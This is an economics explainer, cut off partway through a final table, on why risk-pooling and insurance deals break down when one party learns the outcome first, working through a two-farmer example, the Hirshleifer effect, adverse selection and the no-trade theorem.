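# Why risk-sharing deals fail when one party learns the outcome first

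## Why two parties gain by pooling a risk

Risk sharing means dividing an uncertain gain or loss among several people. Households share risks by buying insurance, and insurance companies share risks with each other by buying reinsurance. The simplest form is risk pooling, an agreement that whoever turns out lucky will pay whoever turns out unlucky. The economic theory of such agreements goes back to the early 1960s, when Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, treated uncertainty as a commodity that insurers could price and trade.

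Two people can agree to pool a risk as long as neither knows who will be lucky. If one of them finds out early, that person will join only if they expect to gain from it, so the other has reason to refuse, and both lose the benefit of pooling. The same problem arises in insurance law, in financial markets, and in philosophical work on whether a rational agent should keep a bargain it would have made before it learned the outcome.

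### Two farmers and a coin

Ada and Bo farm neighbouring land. A wet year is good for Ada's slope but floods Bo's valley, and a dry year favours Bo. The two kinds of year are equally likely, so we can model the weather as a fair coin toss. On heads Ada harvests 100 sacks of grain and Bo 25, and on tails the amounts are swapped. The figures come from a toy model in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), a paper about agreements made before an intelligence explosion, meaning a period of very fast progress driven by AI.

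An extra sack matters more to a farmer who has few. In the model, the value of a harvest, which economists call its utility, is the square root of the number of sacks. Going from 25 sacks to 50 raises Ada's utility by about 2.07, while going from 75 to 100 raises it by only 1.34.

Ada's expected utility is the average of her utilities in the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With no deal, her utility is equally likely to be √100 = 10 or √25 = 5, so her expected utility is 7.5. A guaranteed harvest of 56.25 sacks would give her the same utility, since √56.25 = 7.5. This is her certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a person values exactly as much as a given gamble.

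Her average harvest is 62.5 sacks, and she would give up as many as 6.25 sacks to avoid the gamble. The HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* calls this maximum the risk premium. Someone is risk-averse if their certainty equivalent is below the gamble's average. *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes* (2024) notes that, for people who maximise expected utility, this is the same as having a concave utility curve, one that flattens as wealth grows.

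Now suppose the farmers agree that the lucky one will give the unlucky one 37.5 sacks. The lucky farmer goes from 100 sacks to 62.5 and the unlucky one from 25 to 62.5, so each has the same amount however the coin lands. That amount is worth √62.5, or about 7.906, to each farmer, so both prefer the deal to the expected value of 7.5 without it.

Pooling helps Ada by moving grain from the outcome where it adds little to her utility to the one where it adds more, even though the fields yield no more grain than before. One sack more or less changes her utility by about 0.05 when she has 100 sacks and by about 0.1 when she has 25. Giving up the first sack after a good harvest therefore lowers her utility by half as much as receiving the first sack after a bad harvest raises it. Each further sack helps less, and once the transfer reaches 37.5 sacks, she has 62.5 after either harvest and can gain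 nothing by transferring more.

Without a deal, each farmer's gamble is worth 56.25 guaranteed sacks, or 112.5 for the two together. Their joint harvest is 125 sacks in any weather. The difference of 12.5 sacks is the surplus, the amount a deal can share out. In general, the surplus is the total at stake minus the sum of the parties' certainty equivalents without a deal. An equal split is the obvious way to share it, but many others are possible. Bo would still sign if Ada took a guaranteed 68 sacks and left him 57, though he would bargain for more first. Bargaining may even be necessary, since Borch found that insurers who take the market price as given will not in general reach an efficient result, and concluded that they have to negotiate.

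### When there is a gain to be had

The mathematical fact underneath all this is Jensen's inequality. For any strictly concave utility function u and any harvest R that is truly uncertain,

u(E(R)) > E(u(R)),

where E stands for the average over outcomes. The utility of the average beats the average of the utilities. On a graph of the square root, a straight line between the points at 25 and 100 runs below the curve. Ada's gamble sits at the midpoint of the line, at a height of 7.5, and the sure 62.5 sacks sit on the curve above it, at 7.906.

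The farmers gain from pooling even when their luck is not perfectly opposite. Suppose a separate coin flip decides each farm's harvest. Half the time the two harvests match and the farmers have nothing to exchange. The other half, one farmer has 100 sacks and the other 25, and the payment leaves each with 62.5. Expected utility under the deal is then about 7.703, equivalent to a sure 59.3 sacks. This gain is smaller than before, but it disappears only if the two harvests always match. By Jensen's inequality, whenever the harvests differ, the utility of their average exceeds the average of their utilities.

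Forethought says that whenever risk-averse parties face imperfectly correlated risks, some deal will benefit them all. That holds for Ada and Bo, who have the same tastes and the same odds, but it is a little too strong for people in general. The exact condition concerns whether their fortunes ever move in opposite directions, with one person getting richer between two outcomes while another gets poorer. Economists call a division of wealth comonotonic if this never happens. Landsberger and Meilijson proved in 1994 that two agents can always replace a division of a shared risk with a comonotonic one that serves them at least as well, a result that *Efficiency in Pure-Exchange Economies with Risk-Averse Monetary Utilities* (2024) calls a landmark. If both are strictly risk-averse and their fortunes sometimes move in opposite directions, they can strictly gain.

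Suppose there are two possible outcomes, one better for Ada and the other better for Bo. Each has a little to spare in their good outcome and wants a little more in their bad one. As long as they agree on the odds, both gain from a small swap at fair odds, in which each gives the other something in their own good outcome. Two harvests can also be imperfectly correlated but always rise and fall together, just not in proportion. Whether a deal can help both parties then depends on how much each dislikes risk.

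Two parties can both gain from a deal simply because one dislikes risk more than the other. Suppose Ada deals not with Bo but with a risk-neutral company, meaning one that values a gamble at its average payoff. The company covers her shortfall of 75 sacks in a bad year and charges her 40 sacks every year. Ada ends up with 60 either way, which beats her certainty equivalent of 56.25. The company gains 40 half the time and loses 35 half the time, for an average profit of 2.5. Any premium between 37.5 and 43.75 would leave both better off.

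Ordinary insurance works the same way. In *Insurance*, Collins considers a house worth $1,000,000 that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down in a bushfire. The expected loss is $1,000, and the insurer charges $1,100. An owner who also has $10,000 in cash, and whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, is better off buying the insurance, and would pay up to about $4,650 for it. The insurer can act as if it were nearly risk-neutral because it covers many houses. If the fires are independent, the average loss per house will be close to the expected loss.

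A risk-neutral partner can help a risk-averse one even when their fortunes rise and fall together. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob have equal odds of both getting 100 units of resources or both getting 10. Annie is risk-neutral, while Bob has logarithmic utility and values his gamble the same as a guaranteed 31.6 units. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 in the rich outcome and Annie will pay Bob 8 in the poor one. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66, and Bob now values his position the same as a guaranteed 35.5 units.

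### Once the coin has landed

If the two farmers' coin comes up heads, Ada has 100 sacks and owes Bo 37.5 of them. Paying lowers her utility from 10 to 7.906, a loss of 2.094, and raises Bo's from 5 to 7.906, a gain of 2.906. On tails they change places, so in either case one farmer gains and the other loses.

After most trades, such as Ada swapping grain for Bo's wool, both sides can be pleased with what they have. A risk-sharing deal moves wealth between possible outcomes, only one of which will happen. Its benefit to Ada, 0.406 of utility, is an average over both outcomes. It equals half of the 2.906 she would gain in one minus half of the 2.094 she would lose in the other. Once she has seen the coin, she knows which outcome happened, and the deal has a winner and a loser. Likewise, after lightning has struck a house, insurance on it benefits the homeowner at the insurer's expense.

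So whether the deal is good for Ada depends on when she judges it. Economists distinguish three stages. Ex ante is before anyone has learned anything. Interim is after each party has learned its private information, which the others cannot observe. Ex post is after everything is known. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, showed that what counts as an efficient arrangement depends on the stage at which people's welfare is judged.

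Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives an example in which a seller's preference between two sets of trading rules reverses once he learns what an object is worth to him. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $100 or $20 to the buyer. Each learns only his or her own value, and a mediator sets the rules of trade. Before learning their values, both traders prefer the first set of rules, which gives each an expected profit of $16.67, to the second, which gives each $15. But a seller who knows that the object is worth $80 to him will earn nothing under the first set and can expect $5 under the second.

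The farmers reach the interim moment if Ada peeks at the coin and Bo does not. For a coin that has come up heads, the table compares the utility each would get from joining the pool with the utility of staying out.

| Moment | Ada: joining against staying out | Bo: joining against staying out |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante: nobody has seen the coin | 7.906 against 7.5 | 7.906 against 7.5 |
| Interim: Ada alone has seen it | 7.906 against 10 | 7.906 against 7.5 |
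| Ex post: both have seen it | 7.906 against 10 | 7.906 against 5 |

Bo's interim figures assume that he reads nothing into what Ada does.

Each row tests the participation constraint, the requirement that a party prefer the deal to no deal, at a stated moment. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) calls this individual rationality. The pool meets the constraint for both farmers ex ante but fails it for Ada in the other two rows, even though the terms of the agreement are the same.

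The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes an efficient scheme for funding shared works that fails the interim test because some people who already know how much they value the works would rather stay out. The scheme therefore needs compulsory membership. The Academy suggests that the need for voluntary consent may partly explain why French villages, which required unanimity, enclosed fields and drained marshes much later than English villages, which did not require it.

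A deal that passes the test ex ante can still fail, because the payment falls due after the coin has landed, when the lucky farmer would rather keep the grain. The pool therefore needs commitment, an arrangement that makes a party carry out its side even when it would later prefer not to. A court could supply it, or a neighbour who holds 37.5 sacks from each farmer's store until the harvest is in. David Hume described a related failure in 1740, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) retells. Two farmers need each other's help with the harvest, and their corn ripens at different times. The one whose corn ripens later expects no help in return once the other's crop is safe, so she gives none, and both lose corn. Hume's farmers face no uncertainty about the harvest, but they have no way to bind themselves. Ada and Bo need one too, and they need it before either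 sees the outcome. Crawford's *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules* (1985) is a general study of how unequal information interacts with the timing of commitment.

The calculation that began with 7.5 against 7.906 also depends on each farmer knowing what the other knows. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits David Lewis with the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge, in 1969. In the basic example, it is common knowledge that the coin is fair and that nobody has seen it. Suppose instead that Bo thinks Ada might have looked at the coin, though neither of them has. Her offer to join now worries him, because she would make the same offer if she had seen tails. He may turn her down, and then both farmers lose the surplus.

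## What happens when both parties learn the outcome first

Suppose Ada and Bo both see how the coin landed before signing. Bo no longer has to guess what Ada knows. If the coin shows heads, Ada refuses to sign because she would be giving away 37.5 sacks for nothing, and if it shows tails, Bo refuses. Different terms would not help, because once both farmers know the outcome, any payment is a gift from one to the other.

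If both farmers see the coin before signing, each is left with the original gamble, and expected utility, calculated before the toss, falls from 7.906 to 7.5. Each would give up as many as 6.25 sacks to keep the coin covered until they had signed.

The harm comes entirely from the two farmers learning the facts too early. Both know the same facts, and neither has lied or hidden anything. If only Ada had looked, Bo would also have to worry about her motives.

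A less reliable forecast does less damage. Suppose both farmers hear a forecast that is right 80% of the time. If it predicts heads, Ada can expect 85 sacks and Bo 40. They can still trade away the remaining risk at fair odds, which gives Ada a sure 85 sacks and Bo a sure 40. If it predicts tails, the figures are reversed. Before the forecast, each farmer therefore has an equal chance of getting 85 sacks or 40, and an expected utility of about 7.772. That is better than the 7.5 they get with a perfect forecast but worse than the 7.906 they get with none, because they can insure only against the risk that remains after the forecast.

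Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, the loss of insurance opportunities when an outcome becomes public before people can trade on it.

### Hirshleifer's corn market

The name comes from the economist Jack Hirshleifer. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), he asked what it is worth to know something before everyone else does. He distinguished foreknowledge of things that time will reveal anyway, such as next year's weather, from discovery of things that stay hidden until somebody looks for them, such as the properties of a new alloy. The only advantage of foreknowledge is being early.

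In his model of foreknowledge, people trade claims to corn. Each claim delivers one unit next year, but only if a particular state of the world occurs. Everyone has 100 units of corn now. Next year, each person will have 200 units in state a, which has a probability of 0.6, or 80 units in state b, which has a probability of 0.4. Each person's utility is the logarithm of this year's corn plus the logarithm of next year's. Since everyone is alike, the market settles at prices where nobody wants to trade. A claim on state a costs 0.3 units of corn now, and a claim on state b costs 0.5. The claim on state b costs more, even though b is less likely, because corn will be scarcer if b occurs.

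Now one person secretly learns that state a will occur. Their 80 claims on state b are worthless, but other people will still pay 0.5 for each. The 40 units from the sale buy 133.3 more claims on state a. Someone who expects to learn the state privately, whichever it is, has an expected utility of 10.210 instead of 9.537, equivalent to having 40% more corn in both years. By also betting on how prices will change when the news gets out, they can reach 10.883, equivalent to having nearly twice as much corn.

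If everyone hears the news at once, nobody gains. The price of claims on state b drops to zero, the price of claims on state a rises to 0.5, and people keep the corn they started with. Hirshleifer concluded that this community should pay nothing for the news. The informed trader's profit had come entirely from other people, so information could have a large private value but no social value. People might therefore spend real resources to learn the news first, which would be a waste for society.

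The public news, useless but harmless so far, becomes harmful when people's fortunes differ, as Ada's and Bo's do. An announcement before trading makes some people richer and others poorer, and nobody can tell in advance which group they will be in. Hirshleifer showed that risk-averse people would dislike this extra gamble and "would actually pay something to a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal" the state before the market opened. For the farmers, a claim to a sack if the coin lands heads trades one for one against a claim to a sack if it lands tails, as long as nobody has seen the coin. Once both have seen it land heads, Bo's claims on tails are worthless and he has nothing to offer Ada.

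If the farmers trade first, the same announcement does no harm. Each is already guaranteed 62.5 sacks in either outcome, and the news only reveals who has to deliver grain to whom. Hirshleifer thought this order was more realistic, since trading and news both go on all the time. The effect named after him therefore comes from the case he considered less typical. His view fits a stock exchange that opens every day better than a one-time bargain between two people.

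He was more concerned that people would spend too much on public information. Suppose a horse race costs $100 to run, and knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. If several owners are each convinced that their own horse will win, and each expects to make $90 from betting on it, they will willingly share the cost of the race, even though they cannot all be right.

### When everyone loses

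Nobody gains from an announcement that settles everything, because it leaves no risk to trade and people simply keep their own harvests. They could have done that without the announcement, and they traded only because they preferred to. Partial news is more complicated because it changes the prices at which people trade afterwards, and the new prices may favour some of them.

Schlee (2001), in *The Value of Information in Efficient Risk-Sharing Arrangements*, found that better public information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and the economy has a representative agent. An economy has a representative agent when people's combined demand for claims is the same as the demand of one imaginary person who owns everything.

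The farmers meet this condition because they have the same square-root utility, and their case shows why the result holds. With this utility, everyone wants claims on the various outcomes in the same proportions. Ada therefore ends up with the same fraction of the total harvest in every outcome that is still possible. Call this fraction θ and the total harvest Y. Her expected utility once the news is out is

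√θ × E(√Y),

where E is the average over the outcomes still possible. Without news, Ada's claims are worth half of all claims, so θ is 0.5. If both farmers see the coin first, θ is 0.8 on heads and 0.2 on tails. The total is 125 sacks either way, so her expected utility is

- without news: √0.5 × √125 = 7.906
- with news: ½(√0.8 + √0.2) × √125 = 7.5

Ada's average share is still one half, but it is now a gamble, which by Jensen's inequality is worth less to her than a certain half. The argument also works when the total harvest varies, as long as the average gives more weight to news that implies a larger E(√Y). Market prices ensure that this weighted average equals Ada's share without news.

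The imaginary representative agent always owns the whole harvest, so its θ is 1 whatever the news. Schlee pointed out that it is therefore indifferent to information that every real person dislikes. An economist who used it to measure welfare would miss the loss. Hirshleifer's identical corn owners are also unharmed, because each one's share of the total never changes.

Hakansson, Kunkel and Ohlson (1982) concluded that the case for public information was much stronger than earlier work had suggested. In *Sufficient and Necessary Conditions for Information to have Social Value*, they studied economies in which people trade after the news arrives. They found that the value of the news depends partly on how much people agree about the odds and whether their holdings are already efficient before it arrives.

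Which risks people can trade also matters. Schlee assumed complete markets, in which people can buy a claim on any outcome. When some claims are missing, news can make new trades possible. *Value of Information in Competitive Economies with Incomplete Markets* (Gottardi and Rahi, 2012) gives an example with two people and two separate risks, each of which helps one person when it hurts the other. The available assets let them insure most of the first risk but none of the second.

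An early announcement about the second risk does these two people no harm, since they could not insure it anyway, and it lets them use the same assets to insure the first risk completely. An announcement about the first risk makes that risk uninsurable but lets them insure the second one in full. Suppose they could previously get 90% of the possible benefit from insuring the first risk. The announcement about it then leaves both people slightly better off if the two risks are equally large, but worse off if the second risk is half the size of the first.

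Gottardi and Rahi went on to prove that in almost any economy where enough claims are missing and people are not too varied, some change in public information would make everyone better off and another would make everyone worse off. Green (1981), in *Value of Information with Sequential Futures Markets*, found that better information could help or hurt when people could trade only futures, which fix a price for later delivery whatever happens, but was almost certain to help when they could also trade options.

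### News that people can act on

People usually want a forecast so they can act on it, but a model of pure exchange leaves this out. Eckwert and Zilcha (2003), in *Incomplete risk sharing arrangements and the value of information*, weighed the Hirshleifer effect against what they called the Blackwell effect, the gain from making better decisions with more information.

Hirshleifer had already added production to his corn market. Each person could give up one unit of corn now to get 2.5 more units next year, but had to choose in advance which state the extra corn would be for. At the original prices, 2.5 claims on state b are worth 1.25 units and 2.5 claims on state a are worth only 0.75, so everyone produces for state b. If they all learn that state a is coming, they switch, and each has 202.5 units next year instead of 200. A person who learns it in secret profits more by continuing to produce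 for state b and selling the worthless claims to people who do not know.

Suppose a frost will hit either Ada's farm or Bo's, with equal probability. The farm it hits will yield 25 sacks and the other 100. A public warning before they sign prevents them from pooling, but it gives the threatened farmer time to cover the crop, which saves 15 sacks. Before the warning, each farmer therefore has an equal chance of 100 sacks or 40. Expected utility is (10 + 6.325) / 2, or about 8.162, which is higher than the 7.906 each would get from pooling without a warning.

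The warning is worth having if it saves more than about 8.8 sacks. That is less than the surplus of 12.5 sacks that the farmers lose by not pooling, because the saved grain goes to whichever farmer has less. If the warning saved only 5 sacks, expected utility would be 7.739 and both farmers would rather not hear it. They would do best to sign the pooling deal before hearing the warning. If the warning then saved 15 sacks, each would have 70 sacks and a utility of 8.367, provided that the threatened farmer still took the trouble to cover a crop when half of it would go to the neighbour.

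### Selling the risk or working around it

*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) studies the same trade-off in an economy of many producers. Each producer owns some capital, such as land or machinery, and combines it with their own labour. Some capital will turn out to be more productive than the rest, and producers cannot write contracts that pay out according to productivity.

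Producers can protect themselves in two other ways. One is to sell some of their capital at a fixed price and buy small amounts of everyone else's, so that good and bad luck average out. Gaballo and Ordoñez call this market-insurance. It lowers output because people produce less with capital they are not used to. The other is self-insurance, in which producers change how much they work to suit the capital they have.

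When nobody knows which capital is good, it all sells for the same price, so owners can get rid of their risk by selling. But they also have to decide how much to work without knowing how productive they will be. When everyone knows, buyers pay only what each owner's capital is worth, minus the cost of adjusting to it. Selling no longer protects owners of poor capital, so nobody sells, but those owners can make up for some of the loss by working more.

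Whether the information is good for the producers depends on which kind of insurance is more useful to them. In the main version of the model, free and perfectly accurate public information makes them worse off exactly when their relative risk aversion is above 1 and

α / γ < χ(1 − α) / φ.

Relative risk aversion measures how sharply a utility curve bends. It is 0.5 for the farmers' square-root utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. On the left of the inequality, α is labour's share in production and γ describes how quickly extra work becomes burdensome. On the right, φ is the cost of adjusting to other people's capital, and χ is a number between 3/4 and 1 that rises with risk aversion. The left side is large when changing one's labour protects people effectively, and the right side is large when trading capital does.

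Gaballo and Ordoñez illustrate the condition with α = 0.66, γ = 2.4 and φ = 1. The left side is 0.275 and the right side is 0.34χ, so information becomes harmful once relative risk aversion exceeds about 4.6.

These thresholds depend on an assumption that favours information. In the main version, greater variation in capital raises average output, and capital varies more when nobody trades. Gaballo and Ordoñez removed this feature in a second version and kept the other numbers the same. Information was then harmful at every level of risk aversion they considered, including levels below 1.

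All the producers would be better off if nobody used harmful information, but each uses it because a buyer who ignored it would pay too much for bad capital. Public information would always be useful if people could sign contracts before learning anything, and those contracts paid out according to productivity. People would use it to work out who owed what, just as Ada and Bo need to see the harvest before they can settle up.

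Gaballo and Ordoñez apply their argument to stress tests, in which a regulator estimates how a bank would fare in a crisis. Publishing the results helps the bank adjust its investments but also leads other banks to reconsider what the bank is worth, which can disrupt lending between banks. If the regulator told only the bank, the bank could still adjust its investments, but it would know something its lenders did not.

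## What happens when only one party learns it: the cheating insurer

Ada is in the position of that bank if she looks at the coin and Bo does not. Suppose Bo suspects nothing, and the farmers agree on the usual terms, under which the lucky one gives the unlucky one 37.5 sacks. Ada looks at the coin before she signs, then signs if it shows tails and finds an excuse not to if it shows heads.

On heads there is no deal, so Ada keeps her 100 sacks and Bo has only his 25. On tails Bo hands over 37.5 sacks and both end up with 62.5. Calculated before the toss, their expected utilities are

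- Ada: (10 + 7.906) / 2 = 8.953
- Bo: (5 + 7.906) / 2 = 6.453

Honest pooling would have given each of them an expected utility of 7.906, and no deal would have given each 7.5. Ada's position is now worth about 80.2 guaranteed sacks to her. Bo's is worth about 41.6 to him, 14.6 fewer than with no deal.

Ada is acting like an insurance company that sells cover only to people who will never claim. A party that learns the outcome and then enters the deal only when it will win can be called a cheating insurer, though this is not an established term in economics.

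### Why Bo refuses

Ada's trick works only while Bo does not know about it. Call her the informed party, meaning the one that has learned something about the outcome which the other has not. The argument against dealing with her runs as follows:

1. Whatever the outcome, the deal makes one party richer and the other poorer.
2. The informed party accepts only if it gains, given what it knows.
3. So the informed party accepts only when the other party will lose.
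4. The other party knows this.
5. So the other party refuses.

If Bo knows that Ada has looked, he can infer from her signature that the coin shows tails. Signing would leave him with 62.5 sacks instead of 100, so he refuses, and each farmer is back to an expected utility of 7.5.

Changing the terms does not help. Any contract between them sets what Ada pays on heads and what Bo pays on tails. When Ada learns that the coin landed heads, she will not sign a contract that requires her to pay anything, so only Bo can ever end up paying.

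The deal fails, as it does when both farmers see the coin, but for a different reason. Bo now refuses because Ada is willing to sign, so he may refuse even if he only suspects that she has looked.

### How much suspicion a deal can survive

Let q be the probability, in Bo's mind, that Ada has looked and will sign only on tails. Otherwise she signs whatever the coin shows. Suppose the lucky farmer is to pay t sacks. On tails Ada signs in any case, and Bo pays. On heads she signs, and pays him, with a probability of only 1 − q. Heads and tails are equally likely, so Bo gains from the deal if

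(1 − q) × (√(25 + t) − 5) > 10 − √(100 − t).

The left side is his gain on heads times the chance that Ada doesn't back out, and the right side is his loss on tails. For full pooling, t is 37.5 and the condition becomes (1 − q) × 2.906 > 2.094, which holds if q is below about 0.28.

Bo can accept a smaller transfer even when he is more suspicious, because the first sacks do the most good. One sack is worth about 0.1 of utility to him on heads and 0.05 on tails, so he gains from a very small transfer if (1 − q) × 0.1 > 0.05, or q < 0.5. At q = 0.4, for example, he would reject full pooling but gain from any equal transfer of up to almost 17 sacks, and he would prefer one of about 8. If q is above 0.5, no equal transfer is worth it to him, since each further sack helps him less on heads and hurts him more on tails.

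The farmers can go further by agreeing on unequal terms. Say Ada pays a sacks on heads and Bo pays b sacks on tails, where both amounts are small. Bo gains if

(1 − q) × 0.1a > 0.05b, which means a/b > 1 / (2(1 − q)).

Ada must also want the deal when she has not looked. She loses 0.05a on heads and gains 0.1b on tails, so she gains overall if a/b < 2. A ratio can satisfy both farmers only if 1 / (2(1 − q)) < 2, which means q < 0.75. At q = 0.6, they could agree that Ada pays 6 sacks on heads and Bo pays 4 on tails. Bo's expected utility would then be about 7.51, and Ada's, if she had not looked, would be 7.54. Both are slightly above 7.5.

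These limits can also be interpreted using Bayes' rule. Before Ada answers, the chance of tails is one half. She always says yes on tails and says yes on heads with probability 1 − q, so once she has said yes, the chance of tails is 1 / (2 − q). Her acceptance is therefore evidence against the deal, and the evidence gets stronger as q rises.

| Bo's suspicion, q | Chance of tails once Ada says yes | What can still help both Bo and an Ada who has not looked |
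|---|---|---|
| Below 0.28 | 50% to 58% | Full pooling |
| 0.28 to 0.5 | 58% to 67% | Smaller equal transfers |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 67% to 80% | Small transfers on terms that favour Bo |
| Above 0.75 | Over 80% | Nothing |

An innocent Ada suffers from this as much as Bo does. She cannot clear herself by saying she did not look, because a cheat would say the same. Bo should not keep q low just to be polite. If Ada can look secretly and at no cost, looking raises her expected utility from 7.906 to 8.953 whenever Bo is going to sign. He therefore needs some reason to think she has not looked, or would not use what she saw.

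If each farmer suspects the other with the same probability q, the limit for full pooling is still 0.28, but unequal terms no longer help. Bo needs a/b above 1 / (2(1 − q)), and Ada now needs it below 2(1 − q). Both conditions can hold only if q is less than 0.5.

*Trade and Information* (Morris, 2009) describes a market with the same kind of limit. A buyer values an object at c more than its price, and a seller values it at c less, so a sale benefits both. Occasionally, one of them secretly knows that the object is worth M more or less than usual. A buyer who knows nothing gains c from an equally ignorant seller but loses M − c to an informed one. If the chance that the seller is informed is δ, the buyer should trade only if (1 − δ)c is at least δ(M − c), which simplifies to δ ≤ c/M. For example, if c is $1 and M is $10, the buyer should trade only if the chance that the seller is informed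 is 10% or less.

This assumes that ignorant sellers are willing to trade. If they might stay away for fear of informed buyers, the buyer is more likely to meet a cheat. With δ at 5%, the buyer must be at least 47% confident that an ignorant seller will trade. Morris suggests that a loss of this confidence helped shut down the market for asset-backed securities in the autumn of 2008, including trade in assets that had suffered no obvious losses.

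### An insurer that knows which houses will burn

Collins's $1,000,000 house has a one-in-a-thousand risk of fire and a $1,100 premium. An ordinary insurer with 1,000 such customers collects $1.1 million and expects to pay out $1 million. If the insurer knows that exactly one of these houses will burn, and which one, it turns that owner away, sells the other 999 policies, and keeps all $1,098,900 in premiums.

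The insurer's customers believe they have bought protection from fire, but it sells policies only for houses that will not burn. An owner who understood this would pay nothing for a policy, because the offer alone would prove that the house was safe. An owner who was refused one would have good reason to expect a fire.

An owner who is merely suspicious has more reason than Bo to take the risk. Collins's owner has $10,000 in cash and logarithmic utility. The premium lowers this utility by about 0.00109, while cover raises it by about 4.61 if the house burns. Using q as before, the policy is worth buying if

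(1 − q) × 0.001 × 4.61 > 0.999 × 0.00109,

which holds for any q below about 0.76. Bo gives up on full pooling at 0.28. The homeowner holds out longer because a fire without insurance would destroy 99% of what they own.

*Freemium Model for Information Provision* (Milchtaich, 2026) studies an insurer that can buy a report on a potential client before deciding whether to offer cover. The client knows about the report but not what is in it, so she treats the offer as evidence of its contents. Suppose the client has a 25% chance of losing 1 unit of wealth, and the pain of a loss is the square of its size. Without a report, she will pay a premium of up to 0.5, because the pain of paying it, 0.5² = 0.25, equals her expected pain if she goes uninsured. The insurer's expected profit at that premium is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

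If the report reveals for certain whether the loss will happen, the insurer offers a policy only when it won't. The client works this out and refuses to pay any premium. A vaguer report leaves the client some risk to insure, but Milchtaich proved that no report, precise or vague, can raise the insurer's expected profit above what it would earn without one, so the insurer should pay nothing for the information.

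### Where the argument can fail

A deal can benefit both farmers whatever the outcome. Suppose joining the pool also gave each farmer the use of a mill, worth 10 sacks in any weather. Ada would then sign even after seeing heads, as long as she had to give up less than 10 sacks, and Bo could infer nothing about the outcome from her signature. The farmers could share a little of their risk this way, though much less than with a transfer of 37.5 sacks.

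Ada's knowledge harms Bo only if she uses it to decide whether to sign. She might sign even when she knows she will lose, because she is honest or because an earlier agreement binds her. Bo then gets 62.5 sacks in either outcome, as he would if she had not looked. If he is sure that she looked but thinks it 80% likely that she will sign regardless, q is only 0.2, and full pooling is still worth it to him.

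If Ada has only a forecast, she will sometimes sign and turn out to be wrong, so her signature no longer proves that Bo will lose.

Finally, Bo may fail to draw the inference. Pruss (2019), in *When being right doesn't pay*, gives an example with two coins. A bet pays $10 if the first coin lands heads and costs $16 if the second does. A bettor who has seen that the first coin landed heads expects to gain $10 − $8 = $2, and accepts. But suppose the house has seen both coins and offers this bet only when both show heads. The bettor then loses $6 every time. Someone who had not seen either coin would have expected to lose $3 and declined.

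The bettor who peeked was right about the coin but did not know how the house chose its offers. A reader's comment on Pruss's post points out that anyone who did know would refuse the bet. Real insurers can also profit when customers don't understand how offers are chosen. *Inverse selection* (Brunnermeier, Lamba and Segura-Rodriguez, 2021) considers insurers that use big data to learn more about a customer's risk than the customer knows. It finds that charging customers different prices is much more profitable when they do not fully work out what the prices imply. A 2026 version of the paper, by Brunnermeier and colleagues, describes a dilemma for an insurer whose customers do consider what its offers imply. Finely tuned contracts sort customers better but may reveal what the insurer knows.

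### Refusing to pay a valid claim

Insurers can also cheat by disputing valid claims, which is a different problem. Such an insurer may have no special knowledge when it sells the policy. Some of its customers' houses will burn, and it looks for reasons to pay less only after the fire.

*Commitment and Nitpicky Behaviors in Insurance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this nitpicking. In its model, disputing a claim costs the insurer money, so small claims may not be worth disputing, but large ones are. An insurer that can commit in advance to how it will handle claims chooses never to nitpick and sells full cover. An insurer that can't commit nitpicks whenever doing so saves money. Customers expect this and prefer cheaper policies with less cover, so the insurer's profit falls too.

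Chen and colleagues cite figures on 136,232 complaints about American property and casualty insurers between 2005 and 2011. About 73% concerned the settlement of claims, and nearly 60% of these ended in the customer's favour. They take this as a sign that insurers often nitpick honest claims.

The neighbour who holds the farmers' sacks until the harvest can prevent this kind of cheating, but can't protect against Ada looking at the coin before she hands over her sack.

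### The no-trade theorem

The idea that acceptance is evidence is best known from the theory of financial markets. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, asked whether private information alone could lead rational people to trade. They distinguished events that affect what people own or want, such as the weather, from signals that matter only as evidence about those events, such as a forecast. Their no-trade theorem assumes that

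- every trader is risk-averse or risk-neutral;
- before any signals arrive, the traders' holdings are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no trade based on the events could help one trader without hurting another;
- the traders agree on how likely each signal is given each event, even if they disagree about how likely the events are; and
- each trader then receives private information.

Suppose it is common knowledge that some trade based on the events is feasible and that every trader likes it at least as much as not trading. Then every trader must be indifferent between the two. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, nobody exchanges anything.

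The proof starts from the time before the signals arrived. If everyone would openly welcome a trade in some circumstances, the traders could have agreed in advance to make it in just those circumstances. That agreement would have improved on their original holdings, which were assumed to leave no room for improvement.

The theorem applies to Ada and Bo once they have pooled, because each is then sure of 62.5 sacks and has no risk left to insure. If Ada then looks at the coin and offers Bo a bet on it, he can be sure she only wants to win, and he should decline. Milgrom and Stokey mention that a colleague called their result the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark that he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

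The theorem does not apply before the farmers pool, because their holdings are not yet Pareto-optimal. A deal could still share out a surplus of 12.5 sacks. Ada's offer may be innocent, since she may want to sign simply because she fears a bad harvest, and for any q below 0.75, some deal can still work. Applying the theorem here would wrongly rule out the pool even when neither farmer had looked.

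A related result does cover the case where Ada knows the outcome for certain. Morris compares the theorem with Holmstrom and Myerson's finding that people cannot reach a common-knowledge agreement to give up an arrangement that is efficient at the interim stage. Once Ada has seen the coin, having no deal is efficient in this sense, because any change she would accept both after heads and after tails must make Bo worse off.

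Working out what acceptance means can take several steps. In an example from Milgrom and Stokey, two people consider an even bet of one dollar. Each person's chance of winning depends on a signal that neither sees exactly.

| Signal | Probability of the signal | First bettor's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
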